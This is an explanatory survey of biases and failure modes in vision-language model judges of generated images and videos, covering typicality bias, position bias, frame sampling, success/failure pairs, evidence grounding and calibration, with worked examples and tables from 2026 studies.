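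When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, telling it to disregard superficial changes reduced the rise caused by the written instruction only slightly, from 5.8% to 5.3%.

A mark on only one generator's images can change the ranking, while a mark on every generator's images would raise most scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. Hwang and colleagues made a second set of images with the same generator and settings, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the two sets in pairs. For four of the five kinds of image, the first set won more often than the second only after the researchers manipulated it. Training on such a judge's scores could therefore teach a generator to write the prompt into its pictures.

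### Typical but wrong images

Prototypicality bias is a preference for images that look typical of their category, even when they contradict the prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested for it in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, using prompts that name only a broad category, such as "an animal" near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks. The correct image might show a penguin and two stalks, and the wrong one a robin and three. Both are animals, so a judge should choose only by the number of stalks. Other prompts concerned objects, such as vehicles, or people, for whom the image pairs were based on social stereotypes.

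CLIPScore failed on 72% of 1,000 samples, VQAScore and GPT-4o on more than 45%, and GPT-5 on 24%. Human annotators, who rated 300 image-text pairs, always preferred the correct image.

Ties counted as failures, so these figures don't directly measure a preference for typical images. For animals and objects, GPT-5's average margin in favour of the wrong picture was zero, so all of its failures there were ties. It never scored the robin above the penguin, but it sometimes gave the picture with the extra stalk the same score as the correct one. On the pairs involving people, it sometimes scored the wrong picture higher, by a small margin. CLIPScore's result is stronger evidence of bias, because a metric that just couldn't count stalks would choose the wrong picture only about half the time.

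The benchmark also lacks control pairs in which the typical picture is correct and the unusual one is wrong. Suppose a judge fails on 45% of the pairs where the robin picture is wrong. If it also fails on 45% of the pairs where the penguin picture is wrong, it is just bad at counting stalks. If it fails on only 15% of those, the 30-point difference measures its preference for the typical animal.

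A judge with this preference can change a ranking even if all generators make the same number of errors. It would penalize fewer errors from a generator that usually draws robins than from one that draws a wider range of animals.

### Judges that neglect part of the input

Two studies of judges that grade written answers about images show that the image can have little effect on the verdict. The larger study, *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), covers 26 models and 1,804 samples, each with an image, a question about it and an answer. The judge scores the answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the researchers change the input.

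Their nine bias types correspond to nine such changes. Five remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The researchers measure each fall as a share of the largest possible one:

Fall = max(original score − new score, 0) / (original score − 1)

A drop from 9 to 3, for example, counts as 6/8, or 75%. The table shows the average drop for four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5 in reasoning mode, and for all of them together.

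| Judge | Black image | No question | Black image and no question | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 28% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 59% | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 27% | 91% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 21% | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| Average of all models | 29% | 32% | 55% | 98% | 52% |

Nearly all judges noticed when the answer didn't fit the question, which they could tell from the text alone, but many did much worse when the problem was the image. GPT-5.1's scores fell by 19% on average when the image was turned black, so an answer that had scored 10 would still get about 8.3.

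Judges might have kept their scores because the instructions required a number even when nothing could justify one. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on three models, this time allowing them to decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini declined 17% of the time, but its overall result hardly changed.

The other four changes shouldn't affect the score: a detailed caption added to the question, an irrelevant image added to a text-only task, harmless visual alterations, and relevant words written on the picture. Scores were fairly stable under these changes, with stability averaging between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 means no change. This measure doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so it can't show whether the written words inflated the scores, as they did in Hwang and colleagues' test.

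In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when judges compare two written answers. In one example, the question asked for a park's name, which wasn't visible in the photograph. One answer said so, and the other invented a name. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the name wasn't visible. The researchers call this informativeness bias, a preference for the answer with more detail even when the detail is false.

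One study measured judges' bias toward more informative answers by comparing their accuracy when the better answer was also the more informative one with their accuracy when it wasn't. GPT-4o scored 85.3% in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 points. The gap was still 44.6 points when the two answers had similar lengths, so a preference for longer text explains only part of it. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark by just one point, and the largest drop across six models and two benchmarks was about four points.

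These percentages don't apply to judges of generated images. A judge can grade a written answer without looking at the picture, because the answer can sound convincing by itself. A question about a mug gives the judge much less to grade, although adding the generation prompt makes the two situations more alike. Informativeness bias has no direct counterpart in a yes/no verdict on a single feature. Judges might favour busier pictures over plain ones, but neither study tested this using pairs in which the plainer picture is the correct one.

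The finding that a model can recognise something when asked directly but ignore it when judging does carry over. The tests with black and unrelated images also work for any image judge.

A judge that ignores the picture and answers from the prompt gives every generator the same verdict, which shrinks the gaps between their scores without changing their ranking. But informativeness bias can change the ranking of models that write answers, because some write in more detail than others.

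### The order of the images

A judge that chooses between images may favour those in a particular position. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave judges 300 prompts about life in ten countries, each with three or four candidate images, and had them pick the best. Each judge saw the same candidates in three orders.

Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 49% of its choices, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its pick for 60% of the prompts. For one prompt, about a family lunch in Chile, it picked the first image in every order. Human raters had scored the three images 0, 0.5 and 0.83 out of 1, so the order alone decided whether a user would get the best image or the worst. A judge with about twice as many parameters showed almost no position bias.

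Average accuracy can hide a judge's sensitivity to the order of the images. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges compared image crops produced by different computer-vision methods. Averaging over several orders changed a judge's accuracy by less than four points. Yet the smallest judge made the same choice in every order on only 20% of the questions, compared with 14% expected from random choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, did so on 65%.

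The usual test for order effects is to ask about each pair twice, swapping the images the second time. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, did this for rendered 3D objects and found that about 26% of the verdicts depended on the order. They discarded those verdicts but, without human labels, couldn't show that the rest were correct.

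Comparing two judges' choices is a less reliable test, because both may favour the same position. Seo paired Qwen3-VL-4B with a weaker judge that also preferred early positions. On the 59 prompts where the two agreed, the images they chose had lower human ratings than a random choice would have.

If the order is random, position bias pulls every generator's win rate towards 50% but favours none of them. A fixed order can create a false winner. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first image in 30% of comparisons and is otherwise fair. If a program always shows generator A before an equally good generator B, A wins 65% of the time. A fixed order can arise by accident, for instance when a program sorts files by name. In Seo's data, the default order usually put the same generator first.

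### Images from the judge's own family

Companies such as OpenAI and Google make both judges and image generators, so a judge might be lenient towards images from a related model, which would distort a ranking. Testing for this requires a second judge from another company, to see whether the two judges' scores differ more for some generators than for others. Comparing one judge's scores for its own family and for rivals isn't enough, because its own family's images may really be better.

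The evidence that judges are lenient towards their own output comes mainly from text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analysed 1.29 million scores that 12 VLMs gave to image captions. After separating out differences in quality, they found that representative models tended to favour their own captions, and that models in some families favoured each other's. *EduIllustrate* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro grade illustrated explanations produced by themselves and other models. GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8%, while Gemini gave GPT-5's work 61.2%. Gemini rated its own work about 9 points higher than GPT-5 did. Because each judge scored its own work higher than the other judge did, a difference in overall strictness can't explain both gaps.

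Even for text, not all judges favour their own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'.

For generated images, the evidence points the other way. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored images from six generators.

| Generator | Company | GPT-5's score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's score |
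|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 |
| Qwen-Image-2511 | Alibaba | 4.84 | 5.04 |
| Qwen-Image-2509 | Alibaba | 3.77 | 4.09 |

The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, produced the same ranking. Gemini scored OpenAI's images slightly higher than GPT-5 did and Google's slightly lower, the opposite of what would happen if each judge favored its own company's images.

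In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) had three judges decide whether edits that added rain, snow, fog or darkness to driving scenes looked real. Leaving out every verdict on a method from the judge's own company didn't change the ranking of the six editing methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the other two judges with every company's edits. Its acceptance rate was 24 points below theirs for Google's edits, 15 points below for Alibaba's and 35 points below for OpenAI's. This pattern shows neither leniency toward Google nor self-criticism, although the researchers suggest Gemini may be self-critical because it accepted only 74% of the edits by Google's model, while the other two judges accepted 98%. The study's figures for GPT-4o's verdicts on OpenAI's edits contradict each other, so they can't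 show whether GPT-4o was lenient or self-critical.

Predictability may explain the difference between text and images. Judges tend to score text higher when its wording is more predictable to them, according to work cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, and a model's own writing is naturally predictable to it. Pictures from another model, even one by the same company, may not be predictable in this way to a VLM that only writes text. Two image studies are too few to rule out leniency, especially for models that both draw and judge.

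VLMs share some errors, so using a judge from another company doesn't remove them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares having a VLM pick the best of 16 images from an ordinary generator with taking a single image from the same generator after reinforcement learning. A VLM judge passed a much larger share of the wrong images picked by the VLM than of those from the trained generator, which hid much of the advantage that people saw in the training. A judge from another family and one four times as large also understated this advantage, probably because the picker had selected images whose errors VLMs tend to overlook.

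## Judging frames from generated video and world models

A generated video can contain errors that are not visible in any single frame. A mug can disappear from a table between frames, or jump to a shelf without anything moving it. To grade the video with a VLM, a developer has to choose which frames to give the judge, how to lay them out, and how to turn the answers into a verdict on the whole video. Each choice can produce a wrong verdict even when the judge reads every frame correctly.

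### Which frames the judge receives

A ten-second video at 24 frames per second contains 240 frames, but most judges receive only a few of them. SimWorlds uses five per clip. *WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares world models with scenes built in the game engine Unity. To assess how well a video matches its prompt, its judge receives 18 frames from the first ten seconds.

Suppose a mug disappears from a table 3.2 seconds into a ten-second video and returns at 3.7 seconds. A program divides the video into equal stretches and takes the middle frame of each. The last two columns give the approximate chance of catching a disappearance that starts at a random moment.

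| Frames sampled | Frames nearest the gap | Sampled frames without the mug | Chance of catching a 0.5-second gap | Chance of catching a 0.12-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 s and 5.0 s | 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 8 | 3.1 s and 4.4 s | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 18 | 3.1 s, 3.6 s and 4.2 s | 1 | 90% | 22% |

With five or eight frames, the judge correctly answers "present" every time, and the program wrongly concludes that the mug never left. A better judge wouldn't help, because none of the frames it receives shows the mug missing.

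Hu and colleagues measured this effect on a scene in which a ball hits the leg of a platform, the platform topples, and its fall sets off a row of dominoes. Some stages lasted only about 0.12 seconds. GPT-5.4 answered multiple-choice questions about each stage, and a run counted as correct only if the model got the whole chain right. On Unity's own renders, it got 53% of runs right with four frames per question and 87% with eight. When the ball only clipped the leg, it got just 60% right even with eight frames.

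Hu and colleagues treat the number of frames as a setting to raise whenever the judge does badly on the reference. The 87% comes from the same questions that exposed the problem rather than from fresh data, so it could be lower on new runs. The improvement is probably real, though, since extra frames plainly help with brief events.

For generated videos, the judge received the whole clip with each question, because events didn't happen at the same times as in Unity. Project Genie, a world model from Google, preserved the full chain in three of 15 runs, compared with 13 of 15 for Unity. Hu and colleagues argue that using the whole clip favours the world model, since an event counts whenever it occurs. But if only eight frames are spread across the whole clip, a brief collision is more likely to fall between them. Some of Project Genie's apparent failures could therefore be events that occurred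 in the clip but were missing from the frames the judge received.

A program can instead take more frames from the moments when something happens. GridWM-Judge, the grid-world benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses the simulator's record to select frames from important moments, such as picking up a key or opening a door. A generated video has no such record. For a separate comparison of collisions, Hu and colleagues looked for bursts of motion, had a smaller VLM check those moments for contact, and then had GPT-5.4 look more closely at the moments that passed.

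Comparing only the start and end of a video can also hide a failure, because image quality can collapse midway and then recover, as Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out. Their *WorldRoamBench* tests world models over 10 to 60 seconds of continuous keyboard control, and it compares quality scores within a window that slides along the video to catch such collapses.

### Combining verdicts on single frames

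The right way to combine the verdicts depends on what the developer wants to know about the video.

| Claim about the video | Rule for accepting it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A mug appears at some point | At least one "present" verdict | One false alarm is enough to accept it |
| The mug is there throughout | Every verdict is "present" | One miss is enough to reject it |
| The mug is there most of the time | More than half of the verdicts are "present" | A brief disappearance makes no difference |

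Suppose a judge with 95% recall checks 18-frame videos in which every frame contains the mug. If its errors are independent, it will miss the mug at least once in 60% of these videos, so a rule that requires a "present" verdict in every frame would wrongly reject them.

The program could instead reject a video only after two "absent" verdicts in a row, which would cut wrong rejections to about 4%. The rate would be higher in practice, because neighbouring frames look alike and the judge may repeat its mistake. This rule would also miss the half-second disappearance, which affects only one of the 18 frames. Catching it would take more closely spaced frames.

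None of these rules can detect a jump. If the mug is on the table in one frame and on the shelf in the next, both verdicts are "present". The program has to compare positions, and it needs frames close enough together to distinguish a jump from ordinary movement. Recognizing an action such as lifting a mug depends on the order of the frames, so the judge needs several at once.

### One composite picture or separate frames

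A developer can send several frames as separate images or arrange them in one composite picture. A composite usually shrinks each frame. If nine frames share the space of one, a mug that spanned 1.5 tokens spans 0.5, and small objects may disappear.

Zhang and colleagues asked ten judges whether a series of frames showed a completed task, presenting the frames either as a composite or separately. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs as composites and 78% as separate frames. On average, the judges accepted a success and rejected a closely matched failure 16% of the time with composites and 34% with separate frames. Five judges improved with separate frames and five stayed the same. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063), and the prompts and run dates also varied, so the layout may not be the only cause.

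In 1,620 comparisons using successful runs, switching layouts changed the verdict 36% of the time. Average accuracy barely changed, because the switch corrected 277 verdicts and made 274 correct ones wrong.

The order of the frames also mattered, even though they were numbered. Reversing it changed 136 of 1,080 verdicts from right to wrong and 92 from wrong to right, although no individual comparison was significant after correction for the number of tests. A developer should at least use the same layout and order for every generator.

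### Judging whether a robot completed its task

A video world model can generate a robot's attempt at a task from one image and an instruction, and developers hope to train real robots on such videos. A video that shows the wrong action would teach the wrong behaviour. In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs could identify successful attempts. People labelled whether the task was completed in each of 468 videos from six datasets, and the VLMs were asked to judge the same thing.

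The best judge was Kimi-K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, with 74.4% accuracy and an F1 of 69.5%. Those figures imply about 137 correct acceptances, 211 correct rejections and 120 errors. Its verdicts correlated only weakly with human completion rates (0.29, not statistically significant).

Among the other judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-14B accepted too many failures, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected too many successes. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B was more balanced but still not accurate enough for a benchmark. Khose and colleagues found that pooling the judges' verdicts didn't solve the problem.

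A small example shows why opposite biases in two judges don't cancel. Suppose five of ten videos show a success. One judge accepts all five and three of the failures, while the other accepts only two of the successes and no failures. On average they accept five videos, which is the true number of successes, but they disagree about six. Accepting a video when either judge does gives the first judge's verdicts, and requiring both to accept gives the second's, so either rule gets three videos wrong.

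Khose and colleagues conclude that a single overall verdict is too coarse to support a benchmark. They tested six open models, five of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their results don't show how well the strongest proprietary judges would do. Training may also help, since the Pelican-Sim judge, which was trained on robot videos, agreed with people far more often, though on different videos and tasks.

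### Tracking objects against a reference video

WFM-Eval adds a second method, which compares the objects in the generated video with those in a reference recording of the task:

1. The program matches each generated frame to the nearest moment in the reference.
2. Molmo, a VLM that can point to objects, marks the position of every object on a list or reports that it is absent.
3. A filter requires three detections within five frames and removes movements that are too fast to be plausible.
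4. The program looks for changes in the generated video that have no counterpart in the reference at about the same time.

The program records four kinds of error relative to the reference. In a phantom appearance, an object appears that is not in the reference, and in a phantom disappearance, an object vanishes while the reference still shows it. Position drift means an object strays too far from its reference position, and a position jump means it moves suddenly without a matching movement in the reference.

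If *A* is the number of phantom appearances, *D* disappearances, *J* jumps and *R* drifts in a video of *M* frames with *K* tracked objects, the two main scores are

Object hallucination rate = (*A* + *D*) / *M*

Severity = min(1, (10*A* + 8*D* + 5*J* + 3*R*) / (*M* × *K*))

Lower is better for both. Khose and colleagues chose the weights to reflect the harm they expect each error to do to a robot trained on the video. They also report the unweighted rates, so readers can check whether a ranking depends on the weights.

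The severity score counts changes, not how long an error lasts. In a 60-frame video with three tracked objects, if a mug vanishes and never returns, the severity is 8/180, or 0.04. If it comes back, the return is another change without a counterpart in the reference. Counting it as an appearance raises the severity to 18/180, or 0.10, although the mug is missing from fewer frames. The filter also hides very short errors. A mug missing from two frames in five still has three detections, so the program treats it as present throughout.

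The table shows how five world models scored on two datasets, GR1 (a humanoid robot picking up and placing objects) and AgiBot (a two-armed robot in a kitchen).

| World model | Severity, GR1 | Severity, AgiBot | Phantom events per 100 frames, GR1 | Phantom events per 100 frames, AgiBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 | 0.699 | 10.8 | 34.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 | 0.630 | 17.1 | 27.4 |
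| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 | 0.596 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 | 0.682 | 21.0 | 32.2 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.518 | 0.661 | 20.7 | 30.1 |

Predict2 ranked first on GR1 and last on AgiBot, so a model's rank on one dataset can be a poor guide to its rank on another. On AgiBot, every model had about one phantom event for every three or four frames. Some of these may have been recorded because Molmo lost track of an object and then detected it again, since Khose and colleagues note that Molmo's biases affect all the scores.

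Predict2 and its successor, Predict2.5, were also compared on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, to check whether the scores matter for robots. Controllers based on Predict2 succeeded 95.45% of the time, compared with 86.70% for those based on Predict2.5. Predict2 also ranked higher on GR1, where Predict2.5 produced 52% more phantom appearances at the same settings.

One pair of models is weak evidence, however, as the researchers acknowledge. Any score that separates two models has an even chance of ordering them correctly by luck, and AgiBot's severity scores put this pair in the opposite order. For the test, according to their project page, Khose and colleagues attached a component for choosing actions to each world model and trained the result on LIBERO. They didn't train robots on generated videos, so the outcome may reflect how useful each model's internal representation is rather than the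 effect of phantom objects in training data.

### Successes paired with near-identical failures

A judge may accept a successful run for the wrong reason, for example because the robot moved confidently towards its target. GridWM-Judge tests for this with pairs of runs. Zhang and colleagues start with a run in which a simulated agent completes its task, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They then change one thing, such as the position of the goal, and replay the same actions. The second run looks similar but fails, and the simulator confirms both outcomes.

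A reliable judge has to accept the success and reject its matched failure. Zhang and colleagues report the rate for each, along with the share of pairs in which the judge gets both right. The table shows the results for 100 pairs in Habitat, a simulator of 3D indoor scenes. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates. In the second version of the test, the judge had to work out the goal from an example of a successful run.

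| Judge and test | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both right | Both accepted | Both rejected | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 90% | 23% | 5% | 67% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 57% | 47% | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, with example | 58% | 52% | 16% | 42% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with example | 97% | 21% | 20% | 77% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-5.4 rejected 90% of the failures, but it also rejected most of the successes. In the first test, it gave both runs the same verdict in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Flash. Youden's *J* was 0.18 for GPT-5.4 and 0.44 for Gemini, so Gemini's verdicts would preserve more than twice as much of any real difference between two world models.

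With the example, both judges accepted more successful runs but also many more failed ones. A developer who measured only how often the judges accepted successful runs would have concluded that the example improved them.

A judge that gives every run the same verdict is consistent, but it can't distinguish successes from failures. In a larger grid-world test with 432 pairs, Qwen3-32B accepted every success and rejected none of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 11% of successes and rejected 93% of failures. Gemini 3 Flash judged both runs correctly in 61% of the pairs, GPT-5.4 in 32% and Claude in 9%.

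Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading the frames and recognising the goal. In a separate test with 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the frames with a written list of observable facts from the simulator, which left out the goal and the outcome. GPT-5.4 got 77% of the pairs right with the list, up from 47%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 93%, up from 60%.

### From clean renders to generated frames

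The frames in GridWM-Judge are simulator renders, not generated images. In a study by Hu and colleagues, three people used checklists to rate how well 126 videos matched their prompts, without knowing which system had made each video. GPT-5.4 scored the videos against the same checklists.

| Source of the video | Judge's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity reference | 0.917 | 0.904 | +0.013 |
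| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | +0.047 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | +0.110 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | +0.227 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | +0.256 |

The judge's average score on the reference renders was almost the same as the human average. It overrated the generated videos, especially the two that people liked least. People rated HY-WorldPlay 0.38 points below the reference, but the judge rated it only 0.14 below. Testing the judge on reference frames alone would not have revealed this bias.

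The ranking stayed the same apart from a near tie between LingBot-World and Project Genie, so the Spearman correlation was 0.90. Hu and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare world models with each other. Even then, differences between scores are unreliable, because the judge scores some models more leniently than others.

### When the feature is out of view

A good average can also hide an error on a particular question. One of the Unity scenes is a racing track, and its prompt specifies that the road begins abruptly, with only open sky behind the starting point. This edge is visible only when the camera faces it. The judge scored each checklist item from 0 to 3, and it gave the correct Unity renders only 2 for this item in first-person view and 1 in third-person view. It lowered the score even though its explanations included the fact that the edge was out of view in some frames.

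The instructions probably contributed. The judge had to give a lower score if it couldn't clearly verify an attribute, and "unverifiable in most relevant frames" was among the listed reasons for a 0. Separate instructions for objects were more careful, and counted only the frames in which the object was visible.

The world models also failed on this item, with all 40 videos from the four models in the human check scoring 0. When Project Genie turned towards the start, for example, it drew an ordinary continuous road. The failure lowered each model's score for the surroundings by 0.20. In third-person view, the reference also lost 0.13, so only about a third of that penalty separated the world models from a correct video.

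A judge could avoid such errors by answering "not visible" when a frame doesn't show enough to answer the question. WorldRoamBench applies a similar principle to whole videos. If a world model doesn't follow the command to walk into a wall, its video can't show whether a person would pass through the wall. Xu and colleagues therefore score physics only when the camera has responded to the commands or, in third-person videos, when software can follow the main figure continuously.

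Excluding videos can also bias a benchmark. In a test of liquid sloshing in a bottle, Hu and colleagues found that 15 of 40 generated clips didn't meet their conditions for a valid measurement. They warn that the hardest videos to track tend to come from the weakest generators, so dropping them without saying so makes those generators look better. A benchmark that excludes videos should report how many it excluded for each generator.

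The camera's path also complicates tests of a world model's memory. Some benchmarks move the camera away from a scene and back along the same route, then compare frames from matching moments. If a mug on a table is missing on the return, the world model may have failed to retain it, or the camera may have stopped short and be pointing elsewhere. Xu and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by estimating where the camera actually turned back and comparing 3D reconstructions of the scene instead of single pairs of frames. For the main figure in third-person videos, they combine tracking software with a VLM, Qwen3-VL-Plus.

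## Methods that make verdicts more reliable

A closer crop or more frames can show a judge the evidence more clearly. Other methods change how the judge uses it, for example by having it mark each object before answering or by combining several models' votes. The gains and costs of these methods vary widely, and some reported gains come from how the researchers scored the answers.

### Marking the evidence before the verdict

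Evidence grounding requires the judge to mark where the evidence is before it gives a verdict. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) builds a text-to-image benchmark of 801 difficult prompts around this idea. One prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. To answer "do these dice sum up to 131?" directly, a judge has to find every die, read it and add the numbers all at once.

The grading program divides this work between a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ordinary code:

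1. The VLM answers a few easy questions, such as whether the top faces are clearly visible. A single failure gives the image a score of zero.
2. For a hard question, the VLM locates the evidence and the program draws it on the image. Dice get boxes. For a compass needle that should point at the sun, the program extends the needle with a line and outlines the sun.
3. The VLM checks the marks, for instance whether the line really lies along the needle.
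4. If a mark is wrong, the program tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. Code works out the answer from the marks. It counts the boxes and adds up the dice, or tests whether the line crosses the sun's outline.

The VLM isn't given the expected count, so it can't simply repeat it. For counts above ten, a box is counted only after the VLM has confirmed it individually. This replaces one difficult count with many simple verdicts, which have to be very accurate. If the VLM had a 1% chance of error on each of 23 dice, and the errors were independent, at least one verdict would be wrong in about 21% of images.

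To validate the program, 41 people answered 365 of its questions about images from five generators, with three people answering each question. On 117 hard questions that needed marks, the VLM agreed with the majority on 80 (68.4%) when it answered directly and on 107 (91.5%) with grounding. On easy questions, agreement was 94.7% without marks, so adding them, such as a box around a single red mug, would probably help little.

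Across all 365 questions, the program wrongly passed four and wrongly failed 13. If "pass" is the positive verdict, its precision was 97.8% and its recall 93.0%. These figures measure only how well the VLM read the images, because the researchers ran the human answers through the same scoring code. If that code applied the wrong rule, the human and VLM answers would produce the same wrong result, which would count as agreement.

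Grading takes 59.5 VLM calls per image on average, or nearly 48,000 calls to grade one image per prompt. That may be practical for a benchmark but not for filtering millions of training images.

### Images the program can't mark

If grounding still fails at the last attempt, the program withholds the task instead of scoring it. Grounding may fail because the objects are tiny, overlap heavily or blend into the background. The design rules distinguish such a failure by the evaluator from a broken image, which should score zero. The two are hard to separate in practice because grounding can also fail when text is unreadable or the objects aren't the expected ones, and either may be the generator's mistake.

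Withheld tasks are more common for weak generators. Across 25 systems, the failure rate had a Spearman correlation of −0.92 with the strict score, the share of scored tasks in which every hard question passes. If most withheld images are wrong, leaving them out makes weak generators look better than they are. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that all withheld images are wrong.

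| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 100 |
| Correct images | 24 | 10 |
| Withheld images | 10 | 40 |
| Score without the withheld images | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Score if withheld images count as wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Score if withheld images count as correct | 34% | 50% |

Leaving out the withheld images shrinks the gap from 14 points to 10. The ranking stays the same here, but it might change for two generators with similar scores. The last two rows give each generator's lowest and highest possible scores. These ranges overlap, so nobody could be sure which generator was better without knowing what the withheld images show. Having people label a sample of them would narrow the ranges. Hu and colleagues publish each system's failure rate, which at least shows readers where the problem is largest.

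### Calibrated confidence

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A developer can then accept the confident verdicts, send the rest to human reviewers, and predict roughly how many errors will remain.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 at 60%, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the error is 0.075.

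Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, improve calibration by asking the same question in several wordings. Their method sorts images into groups by visual similarity, using CLIP, and learns from a few human labels how much weight each wording deserves in each group. The learning step favours weights that make the human answers probable, but it also rewards spreading the weight, so that a handful of labels can't put everything on one wording. For a new image, the method combines the judge's probabilities:

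P(answer | image) = Σ P(group | image) × Σ weight(wording, group) × P(answer | image, wording)

The first sum runs over the groups and the second over the wordings. Suppose an image belongs 70% to a group of landscapes and 30% to a group of space scenes. One wording gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for landscapes but 0.3 and 0.7 for space scenes, the weighted averages are 0.84 for landscapes and 0.69 for space scenes. The result is then 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.80. In the researchers' examples, a wording that addressed the judge as a landscape artist got the most weight for pictures of fields and skies.

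Using GPT-4o, they tested how well the method predicted which image people preferred in 14,400 pairs of generated images. The table shows the results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording chosen at random | 0.260 | 66.7% | 0.32 |
| Best single wording on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.142 | 80.4% | 0.60 |
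| Weighted average, same weights for all images | 0.114 | 81.0% | 0.60 |
| Weighted average by image group | 0.091 | 82.0% | 0.63 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from avoiding a bad wording, and 20 labels are enough to do that. Weighting by image group adds less than a point of accuracy over the best single wording, but it lowers the calibration error by 28%. It requires ten calls to the judge instead of one, and fitting the weights takes a second or two on a laptop.

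The judge remained overconfident when two images were similar in quality. In a second test, Slyman and colleagues assumed that neither image in a pair was better, so the ideal confidence was 50%. The judge's confidence averaged about 83% with single wordings and about 70% with the grouped method. Some of those pairs may have differed in quality, which would justify part of the confidence above 50%.

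Both tests concern preferences, and the probability that people prefer an image is different from the probability that it contains a mug. The method could be applied to present-or-absent questions, but its gains there are unknown. A judge's probabilities also become miscalibrated when prevalence changes. If a judge's 90% confidence that a frame contains a mug is accurate on a test set where half the frames do, the same evidence implies only a 32% chance where one frame in 20 does.

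### Closed answers and abstention

Restricting the possible answers is much cheaper. *FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat et al., 2025) uses a VLM to report how generated images portray people, including apparent gender, race, age and religion. The judge must choose from a fixed list of labels, base each choice on visible evidence, and answer "unspecified" when the evidence is insufficient. With GPT-4.1, each image took 4.5 seconds and cost a quarter of a cent.

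To measure what each rule contributes, the researchers removed the label list in one version and the "unspecified" option in another. The table shows the accuracy of two judges.

| Judge and version | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, free answers | 94.7% | 11.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1, all rules | 97% | 82% | 88% |
| LLaMA-4, free answers | 43% | 21.4% | 10% |
| LLaMA-4, no "unspecified" | 45% | 35% | 9% |
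| LLaMA-4, all rules | 99% | 69% | 88% |

Much of the large improvement from the label list probably reflects easier scoring rather than better vision. GPT-4.1's free answers about age were right less than 1% of the time, and Al Sahili and colleagues explain that free answers often couldn't be matched to the official categories. A judge that answers "present" or "absent" already chooses from a closed list, so it has less to gain.

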